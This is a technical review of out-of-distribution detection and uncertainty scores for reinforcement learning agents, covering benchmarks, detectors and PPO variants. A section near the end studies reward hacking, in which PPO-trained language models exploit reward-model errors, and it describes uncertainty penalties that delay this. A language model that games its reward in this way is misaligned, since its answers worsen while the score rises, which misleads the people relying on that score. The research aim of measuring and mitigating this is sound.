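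Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from stored data and has to avoid actions the data doesn't cover, have disagreed about how well random network distillation separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Earlier work concluded that the error does not discriminate well enough to penalize such actions. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) argues that the error could discriminate, but that the way the random network combined the state with the action kept the actor from effectively minimizing a penalty built from it. Nikulin and colleagues used one input to scale and shift the features computed from the other, and their agent, which was based on soft actor-critic, then performed about as well as ensemble-based methods on a standard set of offline tasks. The agent's returns are only indirect evidence of how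 well the error detects unfamiliar inputs.

Two other methods use the prediction error from random network distillation as an alarm. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses it to determine when an expert should take over from an agent that is learning by imitation. The expert keeps control until a set number of consecutive states look familiar, which prevents rapid switching. The score doesn't depend on the expert's action, so the expert doesn't have to supply one at every step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies the method to robots whose actions come from a generative model. Both of its networks receive a compressed version of the observation, and the predictor has two more layers than the target. These methods show that the score is practical, but neither uses a PPO agent, so they don't establish what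 AUROC it would have in PPO.

### What each score needs and what it can miss

The CoinRun and Atari results do not show whether entropy or feature distance works better, because the CoinRun test measured AUROC on new levels of the same game, while the Atari test measured accuracy at one threshold on noise, attacks and other games. The scores do differ clearly in their requirements and weaknesses.

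| Score | What it needs | Unfamiliar states it can miss | Familiar states it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | A policy whose entropy varies between states | Those in which the actor is confident | Those with several good actions |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features from familiar states, grouped by action | Those whose features resemble familiar ones | Rare ones far from every group's mean |
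| Random network distillation | Two extra networks and the familiar observations | Those in which the predictor happens to match the target | Rare or visually complex ones |

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a glass door for the first time. If its actor assigns 99% probability to driving forward, the action entropy is close to zero. The feature distance may also be small, since a network trained to detect free floor will detect it behind the glass. Random network distillation on the raw camera image is more likely to flag the door as new, because its score can rise in response to the reflections and the door frame. But the score may also rise for a new poster on the wall, which makes no difference to driving. Using the actor's features as input instead would reduce the response to the poster, but might also cause the score to miss the door.

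All three scores, as described here, are computed from one observation at a time. They can therefore miss changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor, or sensor delays, where the readings look normal but arrive late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found that delays and changed dynamics were hard to detect in tests with a deep Q-network agent, even with detectors that use whole transitions or longer stretches of a trajectory.

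## Tests with altered observations and dynamics

Any score computed from a single observation can miss slippery floors and late sensor readings, but transitions may reveal them. If a delivery robot braking at 1 m/s normally slows to 0.8 m/s by the next step, slowing only to 0.95 m/s suggests a slippery floor, even though the robot has driven at both 1 m/s and 0.95 m/s many times.

A delay is harder to detect. If a position sensor reports half a second late, two consecutive readings still form a real transition from half a second earlier. They conflict only with the action, as when the robot has begun to brake but the readings still show it speeding up. If the robot has been doing the same thing for the whole half second, there may be no visible conflict.

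Bykovets and colleagues measured value and policy uncertainty under altered physics, using one state at a time. The detectors below use transitions or longer parts of a trajectory, and most of them do not use the agent's own networks.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, separate faults by the part of the system they change. A sensory anomaly, such as late position readings, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly, such as a slippery floor, changes the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A hailstorm can cause both for a self-driving car by adding noise to the camera images and making the road slippery.

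Nasvytis and colleagues use "generalized OOD detection" to mean detecting changes to either the observations or the dynamics. Some earlier work used "OOD" only for severe changes to the dynamics, which left no term for sensor faults.

A detector may be unable to distinguish whether a fault comes from altered observations or altered dynamics. For example, readings that show a robot slowing down less than usual could come from a faulty speed sensor or a slippery floor. Altered observations can also lead to unusual true states, because the agent chooses its actions based on them.

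### From uncertain values to prediction errors

According to Nasvytis and colleagues, Sedlmeier and colleagues built the first practical OOD detector for reinforcement learning in 2019. It was built for Q-learning and used the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's value network as the score. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods on simulations with altered physics and on games with corrupted images. Ensembles detected the changes best, and their results varied least between environments.

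Danesh and Fern took a different approach in 2021. Their detector predicts the next few states from all the states so far and uses the prediction error as its score. In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which also takes the action into account. Each of its networks learns to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state from the current state and action. At every step, the detector draws several samples from each network and measures how close the best one came to what happened:

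$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ is sample $k$ from network $m$. Suppose the samples for the robot's next speed are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m/s. An actual speed of 0.88 gives a score of 0.0004, so ordinary variation barely registers. A speed of 1.3 gives 0.16.

Unlike this score, ensemble disagreement measures how much the predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the outcome, even when both use the same networks. The networks all have plenty of training data on braking at 1 m/s, so on the slippery floor they predict similar next speeds, all of them wrong. Disagreement between PPO critics has the same limitation, because a critic's output depends on the current state and not on whether the last action had its usual effect.

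In their account of this early work, Nasvytis and colleagues write that PEDM did better than Danesh and Fern's detector on tests with changed dynamics and about equally well on Danesh and Fern's own tests. They do not say how the tested agents learned, so their account offers no specific evidence about PPO.

### A guarantee for transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, use conformal inference to set the detection threshold for prediction error, as in one version of the feature-distance detector. Their detector uses several conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it with the help of the current state. The reconstruction error should be high for a transition that was rare or absent in training.

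Calibrating the detector involves running the trained policy in the training environment and sorting the autoencoders' errors. With 1,000 transitions and five autoencoders, there are 5,000 errors, and at a level of 95% the threshold is the 4,750th smallest. The detector raises an alarm only if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. On average, 5% of errors on familiar transitions reach it, and all five can't reach it together more often than that, so the false alarm rate is at most about 5%.

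This bound requires a large, representative calibration set, which consecutive steps from a few episodes may not provide. If PPO training continues after calibration, the policy will visit different states and the threshold may no longer be valid.

The calibration uses only familiar transitions, so by itself it can limit only false alarms, although Prashant and colleagues describe the result as a guaranteed true positive rate. If a slightly slippery floor produces the same distribution of errors as a dry one, the detector will flag transitions on the slippery floor no more often than on the dry one. To guarantee detection, one must also assume something about how much the fault changes the errors.

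Their definition of OOD is also broader than most, covering states the agent rarely met, changed dynamics, and transitions with highly random outcomes. A patch of ice that sends the robot left or right with equal probability could count as OOD even after thousands of crossings, because the outcome often differs from the expected one. They report detection up to 17% better than earlier methods on adapted benchmarks.

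The autoencoders receive the current and next states but not the action, which is reasonable for a deterministic policy because the state determines the action. A PPO agent that samples its actions can brake on one visit to a state and accelerate on the next, so an alarm for PPO would probably work better if it also received the action. Once a delay in the readings has begun, only the action conflicts with them.

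### Faults with a pattern in time

Most earlier tests added independent noise at each step or made a constant change such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often have a pattern in time: a smudge on a camera lens causes the same error in image after image. They model this with autoregressive noise. Under 1-step correlation, the noise at each step is

$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

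where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ is 0.95 in their illustration. Under 2-step correlation, $Y_{t-2}$ takes the place of $Y_{t-1}$.

The agents had trained with uncorrelated noise. At a random point in each test episode, the noise became correlated while its overall size stayed the same, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting the presence of noise. The noise affected only the observation in the sensory tests, while in the semantic tests it changed the state itself before each transition.

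Their detector, DEXTER, examines the last 10 observations. For each input, such as a joint angle, it computes many statistics, including the number of peaks and the correlation between nearby steps. It scores these with an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so fewer splits give a higher score. DEXTER averages the scores across inputs.

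An extension, DEXTER+C, adds up small deviations over time. If $A_t$ is DEXTER's score and $\bar A$ is its average on familiar data, the running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A).$$

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far scores rise above the average score in familiar conditions. If that average is 0.40 and a fault raises every score to 0.45, no single score stands out, but the total grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 0.9 on the 19th step. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that the total would pass it in about 1% of fault-free episodes.

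Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's statistics, 794 per input by their count, with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest of the window:

$$k=s\,\exp\!\big(-d/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $d$ is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

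The table averages AUROC over three noise levels and both types of correlation. The agents in the DEXTER study learned with PPO on discrete-action tasks and with TD3, an off-policy method, on continuous-action tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues follow the same test procedure but do not name a training algorithm.

| Test | Algorithm in the DEXTER study | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
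| Sensory, balancing a pole (Cartpole) | PPO | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sensory, swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) | PPO | 0.53 | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Sensory, reaching with a robot arm (Reacher) | TD3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Semantic, Cartpole | PPO | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Semantic, Reacher | TD3 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The Cartpole and Acrobot rows are direct evidence that a detector can find faults around a PPO agent without using its actor or critic. In the sensory tests on those two tasks, DEXTER+C took 8 to 43 steps on average to raise the alarm, while PEDM with the same cumulative rule took 79 to 199.

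Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why two such simple features detect correlated noise. One explanation is that correlated errors do not cancel out in the average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten uncorrelated values has a standard deviation of 0.32. With 1-step correlation at $\phi=0.95$, it is 0.92. Extreme averages therefore become much more common, even though the individual values are no larger.

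DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of the 24 tests they shared and tied in one. The values for the earlier detectors match those published by Nasvytis and colleagues, so Aljaafari and colleagues probably reused them rather than rerunning the detectors. Aljaafari and colleagues' table shows PEDM ahead of DEEDEE in one of the 12 sensory tests, by 0.87 to 0.82, although they say DEEDEE won all 12. They tuned $\sigma$ on 100 further episodes and do not say whether those contained faults. If the episodes did, DEEDEE was tuned with information that would not normally be available for a detector.

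PEDM did far better on severe faults of the older kind. In Reacher, it scored 0.95 to 0.99 on four of five severe faults, such as random changes to the commanded action, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on all five. In Cartpole, DEXTER did worse on severe faults than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to its window, which still contains normal observations for the first nine steps after a fault begins. They suggest combining the two approaches.

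### An AUROC that cannot fall below 0.5

In the DEXTER study, Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a score that is consistently lower during faults counts as a success. This may make some of the results look better than they are.

This may explain why PEDM scored 0.81 to 0.87 under 1-step correlation in the sensory Reacher tests but 0.50 or 0.51 under 2-step correlation. For uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two consecutive noise values has a standard deviation of 1.41. A 1-step correlation of 0.95 reduces this to 0.32, so the next observation becomes easier to predict and PEDM's error can fall when the fault begins. An ordinary AUROC of 0.16 would then appear as 0.84. With 2-step correlation, consecutive values remain uncorrelated, so the difference stays at 1.41 and a one-step prediction error contains little sign of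 the fault.

A detector that raises an alarm for both unusually low and unusually high scores is different from one that uses only high scores, and it has its own false alarms. Choosing the better score direction for each test after seeing the results also inflates the average AUROC. If a detector with a fixed direction has AUROCs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three faults, its average is 0.5, but reversing the direction for the first fault changes 0.2 to 0.8 and raises the reported average to 0.7.

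### OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, tests eight detectors on nine faults. The agent is a single deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander. It receives eight inputs, including position, speed and tilt, and can fire one of three engines or do nothing. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 fault-free runs, then scored it on 20 runs with each fault. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through.

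Five of the faults were introduced by altering the recorded observations after the run. The other four affected the spacecraft during the flight, so the agent had to react to the consequences.

| Detector | What raises the score | Mean AUROC | Mean delay before an alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | A next state far from all predictions | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a recent window | 0.839 | 49 |
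| Kernel density | Few familiar states nearby | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Dynamics models that predict different next states | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average familiar state | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of trajectory that move apart quickly | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Deviations that add up over time | 0.495 | 146 |

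Two of these share a name with scores from the PPO studies but measure something else. The ensemble here is made up of models that predict the next state, whereas the PPO studies use critics that predict returns. The Mahalanobis distance is computed on the spacecraft's observations instead of on features inside the agent's network. The results therefore do not compare value uncertainty with feature distance.

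PEDM had the best AUROC but the slowest alarms. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out familiar data, and most scores during a fault stayed below that threshold even when they were higher than normal. There were 334 steps left after the onset of the fault, so an average delay of 272 steps means that PEDM often raised no alarm.

### Why scores need matching in time

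AUROC can be misleading when it compares scores from before and after a fault begins in the same run, because scores may also change during a normal run. Suppose a detector gives every step in the first third of a flight a score of 1 and every later step a score of 2, with or without a fault. If a fault begins exactly a third of the way through, the comparison gives a perfect AUROC of 1, although the scores contain no information about faults.

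Mittag and colleagues therefore pair each faulty run with a fault-free run from the same random seed. They compare the faulty run's scores after the fault's onset with the fault-free run's scores at the same time steps. In the example, all the scores would be 2, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC was 0.901 with the before-and-after comparison but 0.539 with time matching. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later steps of fault-free runs as if they contained a fault, the detector scored 0.812, so it was mostly distinguishing early steps from late ones. Time matching lowered PEDM's average much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

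*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found this problem in 8 of 15 detectors, which distinguished early steps from late ones in fault-free runs. In an early trial with one policy and no time matching, adding the action to a transition detector appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was only 0.01 with time matching and ten policies per environment.

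Time matching doesn't isolate the immediate effect of a fault. If a stuck engine sends the spacecraft off course, the faulty run and the matched normal run soon reach different states, and a detector can score well by recognizing that the spacecraft is somewhere unusual. Matching also requires running the same episode twice. A deployed detector can't do that, so it has to account for drift another way, for instance by comparing each score with the normal range for that time step.

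### Results by fault

The difficulty of a fault depended mainly on whether it made the observations themselves look unusual.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Some readings become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 |
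| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Delay | Readings arrive up to 10 steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | An earlier engine command sometimes repeats | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements change only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

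Detectors that use only observations barely detected delayed readings. In the follow-up's LunarLander tests, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, an autoencoder and DEXTER all scored 0.50 or 0.51 on them. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52, while a single model's error in predicting the next state from the current state and action scored 0.69. This fits the braking example, in which the late readings conflict only with the action.

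The delay test is somewhat artificial, because Mittag and colleagues altered the recording after the agent had flown with up-to-date readings. A real delay would make the agent react too late, and the flight might become unstable enough to trigger other detectors.

Kernel density detected the stuck actuator through the unusual states that the fault led to. It could not have compared commands with engine behaviour, because it does not use actions and the recording contains the action the agent chose, not the one the engine carried out. PEDM had access to the chosen action but at best came second to kernel density.

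A detector's performance also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement became 15% larger and 0.927 when movements became 2.2 times as large. Even with the larger change, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would flag 17% of the normal ones. For delays, a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps would flag 85% of the normal ones.

### Other environments and other agents

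Results from one deep Q-network in one task cannot establish a ranking for PPO. The policy determines which runs count as normal, and a PPO agent that samples its actions produces more varied runs than an agent that nearly always takes the highest-valued action.

The follow-up suggests that the ranking can change between environments even without a switch to PPO. It covers ten policies in each of six environments, all trained with deep Q-networks or TD3. In LunarLander, kernel density did better than Mahalanobis distance, scoring 0.82 to 0.75. For a simulated humanoid with 45 inputs, Mahalanobis distance did better, scoring 0.96 to 0.67. Density estimates generally become less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

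PEDM still performed well, averaging 0.917, compared with 0.905 for DEXTER, 0.864 for ensemble disagreement and 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance. These averages are higher than in OOD-RL-Bench partly because the faults were easier. Only four of the nine faults (noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators) could be controlled well enough in every environment.

The new detector in the follow-up reached 0.958. It compares how likely a transition is forwards and backwards, but the backward model added nothing measurable to AUROC. The authors recommend the simpler forward version, which compares each prediction error with its normal range at that time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. In a test at medium severity, the averaging raised AUROC by 0.04 but delayed alarms by four steps.

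They also suggest that including the action might help more when a policy acts more randomly, because the action is then harder to infer from the state. That would favour transition detectors for PPO, but they did not test this.

Alarm delays in the two studies are hard to compare because the follow-up used a much lower threshold, which about 5% of normal steps exceed. PEDM took 272 steps to raise an alarm in OOD-RL-Bench and 12.5 in the follow-up. If scores were random and independent from step to step, a detector with no information would cross the lower threshold by chance after about 20 steps. Real scores tend to stay high or low for a while, so chance alarms come less regularly, but some of the fast detections may still be false alarms that happened to follow the onset.

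### What the label "OOD" counts

Both the DEXTER study and OOD-RL-Bench label every step as OOD after a fault begins. Some of these steps look normal, as in the altered-physics tests of PPO. Gradual drift eventually makes movements 2.2 times as large, but they are only 6% larger after 10 steps, and those early steps get the same label as the last ones. A stuck actuator, which repeats an earlier command, has no effect on a step where the agent would have chosen that command anyway.

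Such steps also limit the AUROC for the action-dependent fault. Suppose the main engine fires on 30% of the steps after the onset, and the other 70% are indistinguishable from normal ones. A detector that recognized every affected transition perfectly would have an AUROC of

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5=0.65.$$

PEDM scored 0.636 on this fault. Mittag and colleagues do not report how often the engine fired, and earlier changes in movement can affect later states, so the highest achievable score is unknown. But the low score may be due as much to the labels as to the detector.

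The label also doesn't match any of the definitions of a familiar state based on visits, reachability or competence. A faulty sensor can report a state that the agent visits often, and an agent may land safely despite a 15% change in its movements. An alarm during that safe landing would be correct under the benchmark's labels but could interrupt a flight that needed no help. Nasvytis and colleagues chose noise levels that reduced the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%, but those reductions are for the uncorrelated noise used in training. The paper does not report how much reward the agents lost when the noise became correlated, which is the change the detectors had to find.

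In a simulator, an experimenter could label each step more precisely by restoring the previous state after every transition, applying the agent's chosen action under normal dynamics, and comparing the two outcomes. For sensor faults, the experimenter would compare the reading with the true state. Steps with no meaningful difference would count as normal, even after the fault began. A separate label could record whether the fault lowered the agent's return, so that fault detection and failure prediction could be tested separately.

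## Experiments in which PPO agents act on their uncertainty

A PPO agent can use uncertainty during training to explore or to discount rewards that may be wrong, and after training to decide when someone else should take over. These experiments mostly measure the agent's return, so they test whether the uncertainty score is useful but don't directly test its accuracy.

### A critic that predicts a distribution

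A robot whose joints wear out, or whose floor gets wet, has to keep learning after the change. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025) designed Evidential PPO (EPPO) for this situation in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*. Its critic predicts a distribution for each state's value instead of a single number. They expect the predicted uncertainty to rise after a change, which should keep the critic learning and direct the actor's exploration.

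For each state, the critic outputs four numbers, $\omega$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These define the distribution in three steps:

$$\sigma^2\sim\text{InvGamma}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \mu\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(\omega,\,\sigma^2/\nu),\qquad V\mid\mu,\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

The value varies around an unknown average $\mu$ with an unknown variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate of the average is $\omega$, and $\nu$ works like the number of observations behind that estimate. The law of total variance then gives both kinds of uncertainty from a single network:

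$$\mathrm{Var}(V)=\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If $\alpha=3$, $\beta=8$ and $\nu=4$, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1. EPPO adds little computing time, since the full set of experiments took 75.6 hours with it and 74.8 with plain PPO.

Averaging over the unknown $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution for the critic's target. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The critic minimizes

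$$L=-\log \text{St}\Big(V^{\text{targ}};\ \omega,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\Big)-\xi\log p(\omega,\nu,\alpha,\beta),$$

where the three parameters of St are its centre, squared scale and degrees of freedom. The paper prints $1-\nu$ in the scale, but its own loss formula implies $1+\nu$. The last term is a weak prior that discourages extreme outputs, with $\xi=0.01$.

The main term of this loss cannot determine how much of the variance is epistemic. A Student-t distribution has three parameters and the critic outputs four numbers, so different outputs can fit the targets equally well. With $\alpha=3$, the pair $\beta=8,\ \nu=4$ gives the same distribution as $\beta=5,\ \nu=1$. The total variance is 5 in both cases, but the first pair splits it into 4 aleatoric and 1 epistemic, and the second into 2.5 of each. Only the weak prior and the way the network generalizes favour one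 split over another, so the epistemic part would need separate testing before being used as an OOD score.

### From the critic to the advantage

EPPO adds a bonus for uncertainty to each advantage:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{UCB}}=\mathbb E[\hat A_t]+\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_t)}.$$

The expected advantage is ordinary GAE with $\omega$ as the critic's prediction. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_t)=w\,\mathrm{Var}(V_t)+\Big(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\Big)^2\sum_{l\ge1}(\gamma\lambda)^{2l}\,\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+l}),$$

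and the two versions of EPPO differ in the weight $w$. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and each of them subtracts the value of the current state. The correlated version treats that value as the same unknown number in all of them, so $w=1$. The independent version assumes that the errors partly cancel, which gives $w=(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.026 at $\lambda=0.95$.

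If every state had the same variance, the current state would supply 98% of the total in the correlated version and 55% in the independent one. The agent is already in the current state when it chooses an action, so that state's uncertainty adds the same bonus to every action and does not, on average, favour any of them. Only the uncertainty of later states can make one action more attractive than another, so for the same $\kappa$ the correlated version directs exploration only weakly.

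Both versions use the total variance, but only the epistemic part falls with more data, so the bonus can keep drawing an agent towards states whose returns are random.

### Results on robots that change

Akgül and colleagues trained simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots whose physics changed every 500,000 steps. In one set of tasks, the floor's friction either rose or fell through 15 values between 0.5 and 4.0. In the other, selected joints lost strength in steps of 25% until they were paralysed, then regained it. The baselines were plain PPO and PFO, a variant that also limits how much each update changes the network's internal features. The table gives the average return at the end of each task, over 15 training seeds.

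| Changing condition | PPO | PFO | EPPO without the bonus | EPPO, correlated | EPPO, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 2,475 | 2,371 | 2,790 | 3,120 | 3,053 |
| Joint strength | 2,310 | 2,376 | 2,881 | 3,039 | 3,074 |

The new critic accounts for about half of the best version's gain over PPO in the friction tasks and three quarters in the joint tasks, and the bonus accounts for the rest. The bonus did not help in every task. When both of Ant's back legs failed, the final return was 2,533 without the bonus and 2,400 or 2,327 with it.

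Akgül and colleagues also chose the size of the bonus, $\kappa$, separately for each of the 14 sequences of changes, using three trial runs on the same sequence. The paper describes EPPO as sensitive to this setting, and a working robot would lack the advantage of such tuning because its future faults can't be tested in advance.

Akgül and colleagues attribute the benefit of EPPO's critic to uncertainty that rises after the environment changes, but the shape of the loss could also explain it. Under squared error, a target that differs from the prediction by 20 produces a gradient 20 times as large as one that differs by 1. Under the Student-t loss with $\alpha=3$, $\beta=8$ and $\nu=4$, the two gradients are equally large. Limiting the influence of extreme targets can stabilize training even if the predicted uncertainty is poor. Testing a critic with the same heavy-tailed loss but a fixed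 spread would help separate the two explanations, but Akgül and colleagues did not run that comparison. They also leave open whether EPPO's uncertainties are calibrated, meaning that their size matches the critic's actual errors.

### Optimistic PPO, an earlier exploration bonus

*Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* had added value uncertainty to PPO's advantage in 2019, to help agents find rare rewards. It starts from an optimistic estimate of how good a policy is,

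$$\eta_1+2\beta\sqrt{\eta_2},$$

where $\eta_1$ is the estimated return and $\eta_2$ is an upper bound on its variance from the uncertainty Bellman equation. In this formula $\beta$ sets the strength of exploration. Differentiating the estimate leads to the advantage

$$\tilde A=A_1+\beta\,\frac{A_2}{\sqrt{\eta_2+c}},$$

with a small constant $c$ for stability. $A_1$ is the usual advantage. $A_2$ is the advantage in uncertainty, meaning how much more uncertainty lies ahead after this action than after the policy's average action. The bonus therefore compares actions directly, while most of the correlated EPPO bonus is the same for all of them.

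The method needs a local measure of uncertainty at each step, and the 2019 paper used the error from random network distillation. In a small grid world with two tiles that gave random rewards, optimistic PPO learned faster than an agent that simply added that error to its reward. Optimistic PPO did better still with exact visit counts, so the local measure had limited its performance. The benefit was much smaller on Atari. Among six games with rare rewards, the paper reports modestly faster learning in Frostbite.

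OPPO is also the abbreviation for a different algorithm from the same year, introduced in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019). That algorithm is an optimistic method with a proven limit on the reward lost while learning, assuming the environment has a linear structure.

### Uncertainty about the reward

When PPO trains a language model on human preferences, a second network supplies the reward. This reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, and it can misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. PPO may then increase the reward by exploiting these errors while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is called reward hacking.

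Uncertainty about the reward is separate from uncertainty about the value or the action. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to any answer full of legal phrases because its training pairs contained no such phrases. After training on thousands of these answers, several critics would all predict the high score and several actors would all produce the phrases, so value and policy uncertainty would both be low. More PPO training would not reveal the mistake, but new human judgements could. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, reward uncertainty normally does not arise because the environment computes the reward exactly.

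Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, built a reward model that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. A standard reward model gives single scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and predicts that people prefer answer 1 with probability $\text{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)$. The new model averages this probability over both reward distributions:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\mathbb E_{z}\big[\text{sigmoid}(z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\big).$$

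If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are zero, the predicted probability is 0.88. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to about 0.73. A wider distribution therefore lowers the training loss on pairs where people disagree, so the model can learn $\sigma$ from ordinary preference data.

Sun and colleagues do not use $\sigma$ itself as the uncertainty, because a given spread matters less when rewards lie far apart. They measure how much two reward distributions overlap, with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

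$$\text{BC}=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\Big).$$

The uncertainty $u$ of an answer is its average overlap with many other answers. PPO trains on the reward $\mu-\lambda u$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE.

This measure can give a smaller penalty to answers with suspiciously high rewards, where reward hacking is worst. Suppose the other answers all have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 overlaps with them by 0.88. An answer with a suspiciously high mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 overlaps by only 0.16, so it receives the smaller penalty. During PPO, Sun and colleagues compared each answer with up to 10,000 recent ones, whose rewards also rise as training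 goes on. This limits the problem when rewards change gradually, but not when they jump suddenly.

The uncertainty score gave sensible results in tests. When labels were reversed on a share of the training pairs, uncertainty was highest near 50%, where the labels carry no information. It fell again as the share approached 100%, so the model had low uncertainty even about entirely reversed preferences. On five datasets from outside the training domains, covering mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, average uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on familiar chat data.

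### The effect on reward hacking

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of quality that PPO does not optimize. Sun and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained the PPO reward model on one half and a separate validation model on the other. They used the validation model's score as a proxy for true quality while PPO trained a 3-billion-parameter language model.

With a standard reward model, the validation score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the uncertainty penalty, it kept rising until about step 3,000 and reached a higher peak, so the penalty delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. An ensemble of five standard reward models delayed the fall only slightly. The validation model learned from the same kind of data as the reward model, so the two may share errors that the experiment could not detect.

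Later work offers a principle for choosing the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution over the reward and derive the cautious reward

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. If two reward models give an answer 2 and 4, the cautious reward at $\beta=1$ is 2.57. A very large $\beta$ gives the average, 3, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score, 2. Researchers had used both rules before as separate heuristics. For a Gaussian reward, the formula reduces to

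$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which penalizes an answer for its own variance however high its mean is, so it would avoid the problem with overlap.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar cases, which is epistemic, from noise in human annotations, which is mostly aleatoric. It reduces the influence of rewards affected by either.

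### Asking for help in CoinRun

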